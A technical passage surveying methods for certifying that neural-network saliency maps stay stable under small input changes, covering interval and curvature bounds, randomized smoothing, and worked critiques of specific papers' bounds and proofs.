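To show that no score changes by more than 0.25, one can prove any upper bound below 0.25 on the change. This can take far less computation than finding the exact worst-case change. The largest change that an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst case. If an attack finds a change of 0.15 and a proof rules out any change above 0.22, the map is stable for a limit of 0.25 and unstable for a limit of 0.1, but these bounds don't determine whether it is stable for a limit of 0.2.

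### Interval bounds on the gradient

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo et al., 2022) bounds Vanilla Gradient by passing ranges of values through the network in both directions. The forward pass gives a range for the value z that each unit receives. If z can have either sign, the method gives the unit's slope the range 0 to 1. Otherwise the slope is known exactly, as 0 if z is negative and 1 if z is positive. The backward pass is ordinary backpropagation with ranges in place of numbers, and it produces a lower and an upper bound for every score in the map.

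In the running example, the network f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), the bounds are exact for both boxes of radius 0.2. Each score has lower and upper bounds of 1 in the box around (1, 1), and bounds of 0 and 1 in the box around (0.6, 0.6).

Wicker and colleagues call a map input-robust if, for every feature i,

(largest gᵢ(y) in P(x)) − (smallest gᵢ(y) in P(x)) ≤ δᵢ

where gᵢ is the partial derivative for feature i, P(x) is the perturbation set and δᵢ is the permitted width. This definition limits the full width of a score's range, whereas the stability statement limits the distance from the original score. A score that starts at 1 and stays between 0.8 and 1.2 has a width of 0.4 but never changes by more than 0.2. A width of at most τ therefore guarantees stability with limit τ, but a stable score can have a width of up to 2τ.

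A second definition keeps the input fixed and lets every weight vary by up to a fixed fraction of its size. The calculation then has to multiply two uncertain matrices, and a lemma bounds the result. Suppose every entry of a matrix A lies within a radius R of its central value in A₀, and every entry of B lies within a radius S of its central value in B₀, where R and S are matrices too. Then AB differs from A₀B₀, entry by entry, by at most

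|A₀|S + R|B₀| + RS

The bound follows from writing A as A₀ plus an error and B as B₀ plus an error. Their product is then A₀B₀ plus three products that contain an error, and each of the three terms in the bound covers one of these.

The lemma can give too wide a range when both factors vary. If a unit's slope lies between 0 and 1 and a weight between 2 and 4, their product lies between 0 and 4, but the lemma gives −1 to 4. An appendix describes the lemma as exact unless exactly one interval is centred at zero, which this example contradicts. When the weights are fixed, the lemma is exact for each individual product. Wicker and colleagues prefer the lemma to checking all four combinations of endpoints because a formula without maximums and minimums is easier to use in training.

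The whole calculation takes about as much compute as four forward passes and bounds every score at once, whereas the exact encoding may need two solver runs per feature. The true range always lies inside the computed one, so a proof of stability is valid. But the method is incomplete, because wide bounds don't show that the map is unstable.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval propagation loses information on both passes, as the three-unit network from the discussion of verifiers shows:

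max(0, max(0, 4x) − max(0, 3x))

For x between 0.8 and 1.2, the Vanilla Gradient score is always 1, but the bounds from the forward pass don't show whether the outer unit is on or off. The backward pass therefore gives one inner unit a gradient between 0 and 1 and the other a gradient between −1 and 0. The score is 4 times the first gradient plus 3 times the second. Interval arithmetic treats the two gradients as unrelated, so it bounds the score between −3 and 4. But both gradients come from the same outer unit, so even if that unit could switch off, they would be either 1 and −1 or both 0, and the score could only be 1 or 0.

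The effect grows quickly in deeper networks. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million routes from each feature to the output, and each route has a product of the weights along it. If all the units are undecided, the lower bound for the feature's score is the sum of the negative products, and the upper bound is the sum of the positive ones. These bounds leave out the cancellation between positive and negative routes that can occur in a real gradient.

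Smaller boxes help because fewer units can be either on or off within each one. If the user splits the range of x at 1, the outer unit receives at least 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 1 = 0.2 on the lower half and 4 × 1 − 3 × 1.2 = 0.4 on the upper half, so it is on in both and the bounds become exactly 1. This works for one feature, but halving the range of each of an MNIST image's 784 features would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. CROWN's linear bounds need no splitting in this example. Wicker and colleagues note that their definitions also work with tighter methods, including mixed-integer solvers, which need more computation.

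### Training a network to have tight bounds

Because the bounds come from ordinary differentiable operations, training can make them tighter. Wicker and colleagues minimise

(usual loss) + α × Σᵢ δᵢ

where δᵢ is now the computed width for feature i, and α sets how much weight the widths get. If the widths around a training image reach zero, the gradient is constant over the whole box and the network is linear there. The penalty therefore pushes the network towards locally linear behaviour, which can cost accuracy.

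| Dataset | Task | Reported loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Predict whether a person earns over $50,000 | None |
| German Credit | Predict a credit rating | None |
| MNIST | Recognise digits | 2% for every 0.01 of box radius in training |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Detect pneumonia in chest X-rays | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Classify skin conditions | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Classify blood cells | 20% |

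On the financial datasets, the attacker tries to make gender one of the five highest-scoring features, so that the network appears to discriminate. On the images, the attacker tries to make the map resemble one of 20 targets, each a small bright square near a corner. A certificate means that no permitted change can achieve the attacker's goal. This is weaker than stability, because a map can change a lot without resembling any of the targets.

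For fully connected MNIST networks, the certificates covered a box of radius 1, which contains every possible image. For the medical images, the box radius was 0.025, and separate certificates allowed each weight to change by up to 2.5 percent. On these images, only training with the bound gave useful certified rates. In one experiment, it raised the share of inputs with a certificate from 0 to 73 percent, while accuracy fell by 20 percent. The paper labels these results DermaMNIST, but they are probably for BloodMNIST, because the text gives the 20 percent loss for that dataset.

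The lower and upper bounds can be far apart. The ordinary PneumoniaMNIST network resisted attacks well, yet Wicker and colleagues could not certify its maps. The maps may have been stable but the bounds too loose to prove it, or the attacks may have missed a violation. Training with the bound removes much of this uncertainty, but the certificate then applies to a different network from the one the user started with.

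Training a network for stable predictions tightens its gradient bounds much less than training it directly for stable gradients. On PneumoniaMNIST, networks trained so that their predicted class provably stays the same had narrower gradient bounds than ordinary networks, but their bounds were still about a hundred times as wide as those of networks trained for stable gradients.

These networks are small. The image experiments used two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 100 units, and Wicker and colleagues report scaling the method to just over half a million parameters. The backward calculation doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values during training. Wicker and colleagues consider current bounds too loose to certify anything useful for a network such as VGG-16.

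### A bound for exact Integrated Gradients

Neither the main text nor the appendices of Wicker and colleagues bound Integrated Gradients. One appendix adapts a training method designed for Integrated Gradients, but uses it with the plain gradient. Still, any method that bounds the gradient over a box also gives a sound bound on the exact integral. The construction below is a direct calculation, not a published result:

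1. Cut the line from the baseline x′ to the input x into K equal pieces.
2. For each piece, find a box that contains the piece for every permitted x.
3. Bound the partial derivative over each of these boxes.
4. Average the K lower bounds and the K upper bounds.
5. Multiply the resulting range by the range of xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

In the last step, the user takes the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints, since either range may include negative numbers. The result is sound because the average gradient along the whole line is the average over the pieces. The user only needs to identify which pieces might contain the moving crossing that prevents an exact linear encoding, not where the crossing is.

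In the running network, the baseline is (0, 0) and the box has radius 0.2 around (1, 1), so x1 + x2 lies between 1.6 and 2.4. With K = 4, the sum of the features along the path lies between 0 and 0.6 on the first piece, 0.4 and 1.2 on the second, 0.8 and 1.8 on the third, and 1.2 and 2.4 on the fourth. The unit switches on when the sum passes 1, so it is off on the first piece, undecided on the next two and on for the last. The average gradient is therefore between 1/4 and 3/4. Multiplying by the range of each feature, 0.8 to 1.2, gives scores between 0.2 and 0.9. The table shows how more pieces tighten these bounds.

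| Pieces K | Off | Undecided | On | Bounds on each score | Proven change from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.24 to 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 41 | 22 | 37 | 0.296 to 0.708 | 0.208 |

The closed form gives a true range of 0.3 to 0.7. If the limit on the change is 0.25, ten pieces are not quite enough to prove stability, but 20 are. Interval propagation with 20 pieces takes about as much computation as 80 forward passes.

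The bounds approach the true range here only because each feature and the average gradient are largest at the same corner of the box. For the saturating network 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and x between 1.5 and 2.5, the average gradient falls as 1/x, so the exact score is always 1. The last step of the procedure does not account for this link. Even with unlimited pieces, it multiplies an average gradient of 0.4 to 0.667 by a distance of 1.5 to 2.5 and returns 0.6 to 1.67. Splitting the range of x into ten parts narrows the bounds to between 0.93 and 1.07. Completeness gives the exact score in this case, because the network has only one feature and its score must equal f(x) − f(0), which is 1.

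Increasing the number of pieces, K, cannot remove the looseness that comes from depth. Each piece's box becomes thinner along the line, but it must still contain the points for all permitted inputs. Near the input, the box is almost as large as the original one, so units there stay undecided. Interval bounds on a deep network therefore remain wide unless the user also splits the perturbation set or uses a tighter method.

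The same idea works for the sums that software computes, without splitting the path into pieces. The user bounds the gradient at each of the m sample points and averages the bounds. For the five-step sum in the box around (1, 1), this gives scores between 0.32 and 0.72, the same range that the exact encoding gave after solving a mixed-integer problem. For SmoothGrad with frozen noise, the user bounds the gradient once per noisy copy and averages in the same way.

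### Bounds from slope and curvature

For networks with smooth activation functions, we can also bound the change using calculus. Let C be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which measures how sharply the class score can curve. Between two inputs x and y, the Vanilla Gradient map changes by at most C times the distance between them.

Integrated Gradients needs both constants. Moving the input changes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which contributes at most G per unit of distance. It also moves the points on the line, but a point at fraction α moves only α times as far as the input, and the average of α is 1/2. Direct calculation then gives

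‖IG(y) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (G + ½ × C × maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|) × ‖y − x‖

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* proves bounds of this form for a network with a single unit, H(w·x), where H is a smooth activation function. Here, G is the largest slope of H times ‖w‖, and C is the largest second derivative of H times ‖w‖². The paper's bound for Integrated Gradients is slightly looser because it uses the full distance ‖x − x′‖ instead of the largest difference in one feature.

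If softplus with β = 10 replaces the ReLU in the running network, G is at most √2 and C is 5. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the bound on the change in Integrated Gradients is then 3.9 times the distance the input moves. With β = 100, C rises to 50 and the bound to 26 times the distance. As softplus approaches the ReLU, the bound grows without limit, because a ReLU network's gradient jumps and has no finite Lipschitz constant. Yet within the box of radius 0.2 around this input, exact Integrated Gradients on the ReLU network changes by no more than the distance moved. The bound is loose because the formula uses the maximum possible curvature at every point on the line, although only a short part of the line passes through the sharp bend.

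A single constant for the whole input space also doesn't account for where the input is. In the softplus network with β = 10, moving from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8) changes the Vanilla Gradient map by about 0.003. The bound for that distance is 1.4, because C is set by the bend near the line x1 + x2 = 1, which this move never reaches.

### Estimating the worst change from one point

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, avoid global constants by measuring how the map changes at the input itself. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each feature at x, and let ξ be its largest singular value, the most by which J can stretch a vector. Their first theorem states that every change of the input by a distance of at most ε satisfies

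‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖ ≤ ξ × ε

where M is the saliency map and δ is the change of the input. For a box of radius ε, finding the worst corner exactly is NP-hard, so a second theorem uses a looser limit:

‖M(x + δ) − M(x)‖ ≤ ε × √(Σᵢⱼ |Pᵢⱼ|), where P = JJᵀ

Both theorems assume that the network is twice differentiable and that the map is linear throughout the perturbation set. Requiring the predicted class to stay the same doesn't lower the first bound, because the worst change occurs in two opposite directions and at least one of them moves away from the runner-up class.

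Neither assumption holds for Vanilla Gradient on a ReLU network. In the running network, the map is constant near (0.6, 0.6), so J and the bound are both zero there, but the map changes from (1, 1) to (0, 0) within a distance of 0.2. The failure is less obvious for Integrated Gradients. At (1, 1), software that differentiates a ten-step sum calculates that each score changes half as fast as its feature, because it leaves out the crossing's movement. This predicts that each score changes by 0.05 from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), but the exact scores change by 0.1.

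Wang and Kong therefore replace the ReLUs with softplus units, as the attacks on saliency maps do. The bound then describes the softplus network, and it holds only if that network's map is close to linear. At (0.6, 0.6) with β = 10 and ε = 0.2, the bound on the Vanilla Gradient change is 0.42, but moving a distance of 0.2 straight towards the border changes the map by 0.82.

To allow for such errors, Wang and Kong multiply the bound by a correction factor. They move the input by ε in the direction v that J stretches most and measure the actual change. If the change exceeds ξ × ε, they scale the bound up to match. This tests only one direction, so it doesn't prove that the bound holds in all of them. The result can also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign, because the software that finds v can validly return either v or −v. In the softplus example, the factor is 1.94 if the input moves towards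 the border. If it moves away, the factor is 1, so the corrected bound stays at 0.42 and is still false.

In practice, the estimates were often good. Wang and Kong ran over 10 million attacks on networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most of these networks were trained to resist attacks on predictions or maps. The table gives the Integrated Gradients results for one training method, which protects against both.

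| Dataset | ε | Average change under attack | First bound | Attacked maps beyond it | Corrected bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0.1784 | 0.4964 | 1.32% | 0.5145 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.05 | 0.0403 | 0.0453 | 1.91% | 0.0507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.0240 | 0.1692 | 0.09% | 0.1692 |

In this test, across all networks, up to 6.2 percent of attacked maps exceeded the first bound, so the linearity assumption sometimes failed even on networks trained to be smooth. No attacked map exceeded the corrected bound or the looser bound for boxes. However, the distance-limited tests used PGD, an attack usually aimed at the predicted class. Only the box tests used Ghorbani and colleagues' method, which targets the map itself. Wang and Kong's number is a useful estimate of the worst change, but it can't serve as a certificate for a ReLU network.

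### Adversarial training and smoothed feature maps

The curvature bounds suggest training the network so that its gradient varies more slowly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tests adversarial training with and without a smoothing block placed after the network's first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block applies a Gaussian filter to each feature map, mixes the filtered maps using learned weights and adds the result to the original maps.

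No theorem in the paper bounds the maps of the trained LeNet and ResNet classifiers used in the experiments, because the proof covers only a single unit. The smoothing block doesn't impose a bound either, because the unfiltered feature maps also pass through it. The evidence for the method is therefore empirical. The table gives relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, and lower values are better.

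| Map and dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Vanilla Gradient, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Vanilla Gradient, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Integrated Gradients, Fashion-MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
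| Integrated Gradients, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Smoothing helped in every row, but the ordinary network had the best value in each. Adversarial training did improve stability under Gaussian noise in the image, and smoothing improved it further. Which network has the more stable maps therefore depends on whether the user compares the change in the map with the change in the image or in the class scores.

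Accuracy fell more than in most of the experiments by Wicker and colleagues. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 89.9 percent to 79.9 percent with adversarial training and to 80.3 percent with both adversarial training and smoothing. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, it fell from 96.3 percent to 70.8 percent with adversarial training and to 66.6 percent with both. In a study, 65 participants rated the smoothed networks' maps as more sufficient and trustworthy, but such ratings don't establish how much a map can change.

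### Changing the attribution formula instead

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* leaves the network alone and modifies Integrated Gradients. The method, ERIG, follows the same line from the baseline. At each step, it divides the change in the class score among the features, giving feature i the share

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Here gᵢ is the partial derivative at that point, and τ is a temperature chosen by the user, not the stability threshold. A low temperature assigns nearly all of the change to the features with the largest gradients, while a high one divides it almost equally. The shares always add up to 1, so the scores still add up to f(x) − f(x′).

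The paper's theorem splits the change in the map into two parts. One comes from the change in the class score along the line, and the other from the change in the shares. If D is the distance from baseline to input and η is the change in the input, then

‖change in map‖ ≤ (G + ½CD) × ‖η‖ + (G²CD / 2τ) × ‖η‖

apart from terms that shrink with the square of ‖η‖. Raising the temperature lowers only the second part. This describes how the temperature affects the bound, but it doesn't prove that ERIG is more stable than Integrated Gradients, which has the smaller bound of the two. For the softplus network at (1, 1) with β = 10, the bounds are 3.9 times the distance moved for Integrated Gradients and 7.3 times for ERIG at τ = 3.

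The theorem also gives no usable number for most image classifiers. The paper calls the constants "generally intractable" for deep networks and sets the temperature by experiment. It mentions networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 as a possible exception but leaves them to future work. For ReLU networks, the theorem applies only to a version blurred with Gaussian noise. The constant C grows as the blur shrinks, so the bound becomes useless for the original network.

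The paper compares the methods on six ImageNet classifiers, using the largest change in the map over 50 random perturbations of each of 100 images. On average, ERIG was about 55 times as stable as the next-best method. For ResNet101, the largest change fell from 0.687 with Integrated Gradients to 0.000086 with ERIG, a factor of about 8,000. The paper also reports that the advantage persists when an attacker chooses the perturbations. Both the random and the adversarial tests give only lower bounds on the worst-case change.

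Part of this gain probably comes from ERIG's smaller scores. ERIG spreads the total over all the pixel values, so each score can be tiny and change very little. Relative input stability corrects for this by dividing the change by the length of the original map. On that measure, ERIG beat Integrated Gradients by a factor of 28 on ResNet101 and 4 on ViT-Base, but did worse on a transformer trained to recognise pet breeds, at 26.0 against 10.2.

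A high temperature stabilizes the map partly by making it depend less on the gradients. If the network in the running example had a third feature that didn't affect its output, Integrated Gradients would give that feature a score of 0. At the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, ERIG with τ = 3 gives it 0.26 and each of the other two 0.37, out of a total of 1. As the temperature rises, all three scores approach 1/3. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* notes that high temperatures blur the distinction between features. At τ = 3, ERIG's maps still located objects better on average than those of competing methods, so they retain useful information about the image.

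## How to certify a smoothed map by sampling

Unlike interval bounds, a bound on a map averaged over Gaussian noise needs no information about the network's layers. Averaging prevents an exact encoding of the expected SmoothGrad map, but it also limits how fast the map can change. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs have overlapping distributions, so their averaged maps can't be far apart. Bounding an average this way is called randomized smoothing, and researchers first used it to certify class labels.

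### The shift bound

Let g be a score between 0 and 1 for one feature, and let p be its average over noisy copies of the input, with noise of standard deviation σ. If the input moves by δ, the new average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that these limits hold for any architecture and any input. The lower limit follows in four steps:

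1. Moving the input moves the cloud of noisy copies but doesn't change g. The task is to find how low the average of g over the moved cloud can be, given that its average over the original cloud is p.
2. Replace each value of g with a coin flip that gives 1 with probability g and 0 otherwise. Both averages stay the same, so only the values 0 and 1 matter.
3. The new average is lowest if the ones lie where the moved cloud is thinnest compared with the original. Those points lie behind a flat border at right angles to δ.
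4. For a share p of the original cloud to lie behind this border, the border must be Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of the input. The move shortens that distance by ‖δ‖/σ, and applying Φ to what remains gives the bound.

Levine and colleagues prove the bound this way, using a lemma that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved for classifiers.

In the running network, f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), each Vanilla Gradient score is 0 or 1, so the bound applies directly. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, p is 0.921. The shift δ = (−0.2, −0.2) has length 0.283, so ‖δ‖/σ is 0.566 and the bound is Φ(1.414 − 0.566) = 0.802. This equals the true expected score at (0.8, 0.8), because the border of the activation region is flat and δ points straight at it. The shift (−0.2, 0.2) has the same length, so the bound is still 0.802, but the true expected score stays at 0.921 because this shift runs parallel to the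 border.

Within the Euclidean ball of radius 0.283 around (1, 1), the expected scores stay between 0.802 and 0.976, so they change by at most 0.12 from their values at the center.

### The price of estimating the average

For a deep network, p has no formula, so the user estimates it from n noisy copies and subtracts a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is valid for any values between 0 and 1. For one score and 95 percent confidence, it is

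c = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

With 50 copies, c is 0.192. If the sample average is 0.921, the certified value after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.921 − 0.192) − 0.566), or about 0.52. With the same average, using 18,400 copies reduces c to 0.01 and raises the certified value to 0.78. When every copy gives exactly 0 or 1, as here, an exact binomial interval is tighter. If 46 of 50 copies give 1, this interval certifies 0.62.

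The next table repeats the calculation for other noise levels, again assuming that the sample average equals the expected score.

| σ | Expected score at (1, 1) | Expected score at (0.8, 0.8) | Certified with 50 copies | Certified with 18,400 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.65 |

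At σ = 0.1, the expected score hardly changes, but sampling 50 noisy copies certifies almost nothing. This is because the shift is 2.8 standard deviations, and a sample of 50 can't rule out a rare event that becomes common after such a shift. More noise strengthens the certificate up to a point, but it also moves the map further from Vanilla Gradient.

The 95 percent confidence applies only to the noise drawn at the original input. If the estimate there is within its margin, the bound holds for every neighbour, so the chances of failure don't add up across neighbours. However, the bound limits the neighbour's expected map, while software would display a sample average with its own sampling error. Freezing the noise vectors doesn't solve this, because an attacker who knows them can look for a neighbour whose sample average is far from its expected map.

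### Certifying the overlap of the top features

Levine and colleagues apply the bound to Sparsified SmoothGrad, which replaces each gradient with a list of zeros and ones before averaging. To certify it against every shift of length at most ρ, the user proceeds as follows:

1. Draw q noisy copies of the image and compute the absolute value of the gradient at each.
2. In each of these maps, set a chosen fraction of the entries, such as the largest 10 percent, to 1 and the rest to 0.
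3. Average the results. Each feature's score is now the share of copies in which it ranked near the top.
4. Compute a margin c that covers all d features at once. For 95 percent confidence, this replaces ln(2/0.05) in the formula above with ln(2d/0.05).
5. Find the largest i, up to K, for which the i-th highest score a and the (2K − i)-th highest score b satisfy Φ(Φ⁻¹(a − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c ≥ b.

Then at least i of the top K features stay in the expected map's top K at every permitted neighbour. The shift counts twice because one feature's score may fall while another's rises.

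The comparison with rank 2K − i comes from a counting argument. Suppose K = 10 and the test succeeds for i = 8, so the original top 8 features still score at least as high as every feature that started in 12th place or lower. If fewer than 8 of the original top 10 stayed in the top 10, there would be at least three newcomers. Newcomers start in 11th place or lower, so at least one of the three must have started in 13th place or lower. The original top 8 would all score at least as high as that newcomer, so they would all be in the new top 10, contradicting the assumption that fewer than 8 stayed.

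For ImageNet, Levine and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier, 64 validation images and a radius of ρ = 0.03 for pixel values from 0 to 1. They certified the overlap of the top 20 percent of features, or about 30,100 out of 150,528. Based on their margin calculation, they raised the number of copies from SmoothGrad's usual 50 to 8,192, which lowers c from 0.395 to 0.031. In their plot, the overlap certified for at least 60 percent of the images is clearly above zero for Sparsified SmoothGrad.

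For example, when σ = 0.2, the formula guarantees that a feature ranking near the top in half of the copies stays above any feature that does so in fewer than 32 percent.

Another theorem in the paper certifies the rank of a single feature. Suppose each copy marks the top 10 percent of features, and a given feature is marked in at least half of the copies. With the settings above, its score stays at or above 0.32 at every permitted neighbour. The scores of all features add up to 10 percent of their number, so at most 10/0.32, or about 31 percent, can score that high. The feature therefore stays in about the top 31 percent.

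### Why ordinary SmoothGrad gets a weaker certificate

The shift bound needs scores between 0 and 1, but partial derivatives have no such limits. If every derivative lies between −G and G, the user can add G and divide by 2G, though a large G makes the bound useless. With G = 10 and typical scores around 0.01, nearly all the rescaled scores are close to 0.5. For ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.2, the bound then allows a rescaled score to fall from 0.5 to 0.44, a fall of 1.2 in the original units.

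Levine and colleagues instead took absolute values and divided each noisy copy's map by its largest entry. With 50 copies, the margins alone require two scores to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with 8,192 copies, the certificates guaranteed almost nothing. For a variant that averages squared gradients, the best certified overlap was 0.00023 of the top K, or about 7 of the 30,100 features.

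The likely reason is that a few extreme entries set the scale and push the other scores towards zero. At σ = 0.2, a feature with an average below about 0.09 can't provably outrank anything, because the shift and the margins use up its whole score. Levine and colleagues also tested a relaxed version of Sparsified SmoothGrad that keeps intermediate values. Its certificates guaranteed almost nothing at first, but setting the largest 1 percent of entries to 1 made them almost as strong as those of the fully sparsified map.

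In attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the relaxed version was clearly more stable than SmoothGrad, but the variant with squared gradients was about as stable as the relaxed version, even though its certificate on ImageNet was negligible. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate appears loose for the larger perturbations in these attacks.

### A cosine certificate and a flaw in its proof

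Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, aim to certify the direction of a map without reducing its scores to zeros and ones. They draw the noise uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius r and average the maps. When the input moves by at most ε, the ball moves with it, and only the parts that don't overlap can change the average. If no map is longer than M, the average changes by at most

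M × V_U/V_S

Here V_S is the volume of one ball, and V_U is the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two balls. From this, Wang and Kong derive the following lower bound on the cosine similarity between the smoothed maps h(x) and h(y):

T = ‖h(x)‖ / √(‖h(x)‖² + (M × V_U/V_S)²)

The experiments tested the bound with Integrated Gradients, using 100,000 noisy copies per image. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier, T was between 0.26 and 0.30 for ε = 0.5, and between 0.18 and 0.20 for ε = 2. On MNIST it ranged from 0.30 to 0.64 for ε = 0.5. None of the 200,000 attacks on MNIST images for each pair of r and ε pushed the similarity below the bound.

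The limit on the change in the average is correct, but the bound on cosine similarity doesn't follow from it. The proof assumes that the worst change is perpendicular to the map, but a change of the same length that points partly against it can turn the map further. For a map of length 1 and a change of length 0.5, a perpendicular change gives a cosine similarity of 0.894, while the worst change gives 0.866.

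A network with one feature shows that the theorem itself is false:

−max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Its gradient is 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right, so M = 1. With r = 1, the smoothed score is 0.25 at x = −0.25 and −0.25 at x = 0.25. The two scores have opposite signs, so the cosine similarity of the maps is −1. The two noise intervals have length 2 and differ over a total length of 1, so V_U/V_S is 0.5 and the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.447 on the similarity.

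The published values have another problem. An average of maps can't be longer than the longest map, so ‖h(x)‖ is at most M. T therefore has an upper bound that depends only on how much the balls overlap. The table compares the published MNIST values for ε = 0.5 with this bound, calculated directly. IGR is a training method that penalises changes in the direction of the Integrated Gradients map.

| Noise radius r | T, ordinary training | T, IGR | Ceiling on T |
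|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.415 | 0.447 |
| 1.5 | 0.339 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| 2.5 | 0.414 | 0.521 | 0.449 |
| 3.5 | 0.506 | 0.639 | 0.464 |

Several values exceed the ceiling, so the M used for them was probably too small. Wang and Kong call Integrated Gradients well bounded because of completeness, but completeness limits the sum of the scores, not the length of the map. For example, the map (0.6, −0.6) has a sum of 0 but a length of 0.85.

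A correct version of the bound replaces T with

√(1 − (M × V_U/(V_S × ‖h(x)‖))²)

and says nothing unless the two balls share more than half of their volume. In high dimensions, balls lose their overlap after a very small shift. With r = 3.5, they share half of it only if ε is below about 0.17 on MNIST and 0.012 on ImageNet, far less than the tested values.

The experiments still give useful evidence about stability under attack. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, smoothing raised the overlap of the top Integrated Gradients features from 0.474 to 0.530. On robustly trained networks, it sometimes lowered the overlap. Smoothing barely affected how well the maps located objects in 5,000 ImageNet examples, where the score went from 0.402 to 0.409. Wang and Kong concede that their bound becomes trivial when M is very large, but they don't discuss the flaw in the proof.

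The Gaussian shift bound offers a sound way to certify direction. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, use it for image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector of length 1. They compare each noisy copy's vector with the vector of the original image and convert the cosine similarity s into a score between 0 and 1, (1 + s)/2. If the average of this score is S, the averaged vector at any input within distance ε has a similarity to the original vector of at least

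2 × Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) exceeds ε/σ. The proof needs only vectors of length 1, so it would also cover nonzero saliency maps after rescaling. If noisy maps had an average similarity of 0.6 to the original map, S would be 0.8. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, the certified similarity would be 0.34, before any margin for sampling.

### Certifying one pixel at a time

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately, so users can see which parts of a heatmap to trust. They couldn't learn this from a single number for the whole image. The method computes a map for every noisy copy and labels the top K percent of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant". It certifies a pixel if the probability of one label is above a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.75. Otherwise it abstains and shows the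 pixel in grey. The method uses only the finished maps, so it works with any attribution method.

The guarantee covers every shift shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75)

With σ = 0.15, the radius is 0.10. By the shift bound, a label with a share above 0.75 keeps a share above 0.5 within that distance, so the pixel can't switch from important to unimportant. However, the neighbour's share may fall below 0.75, and the method would then abstain. For example, if 76 percent of noisy copies label a pixel important, a shift of half the radius can lower the share to 64 percent. Anani and colleagues' theorem is therefore too strong as stated, because it says the neighbour's output for the pixel is identical.

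The experiments covered 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 images, 100 noisy copies of each and a confidence level of 99.9 percent. For maps computed at the input pixels of ResNet-18, Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients had almost no certified pixels. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records how the class score changes, had the highest share of certified pixels, followed by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation.

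Anani and colleagues attribute the poor result for Integrated Gradients to its dependence on the size of the input values. This can't be the whole explanation, because Vanilla Gradient doesn't multiply by the input and did just as badly. The rates are also low because the test is strict. For a single pixel, at least 89 of the 100 copies must agree before a binomial test can confirm a share above 0.75 with this confidence. A pixel that is important in 60 percent of copies gets no certificate, even if that percentage is nearly the same at every neighbour.

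When Anani and colleagues raised the required share to 0.95, no method certified any pixels at the input. They conclude that such a strict requirement needs more samples, and a simple calculation supports this. If a label's true share were 0.95, all 100 copies would agree with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. That exceeds the permitted error of 0.1 percent, so even full agreement isn't enough to certify a pixel. Certifying a single pixel takes at least 135 copies.

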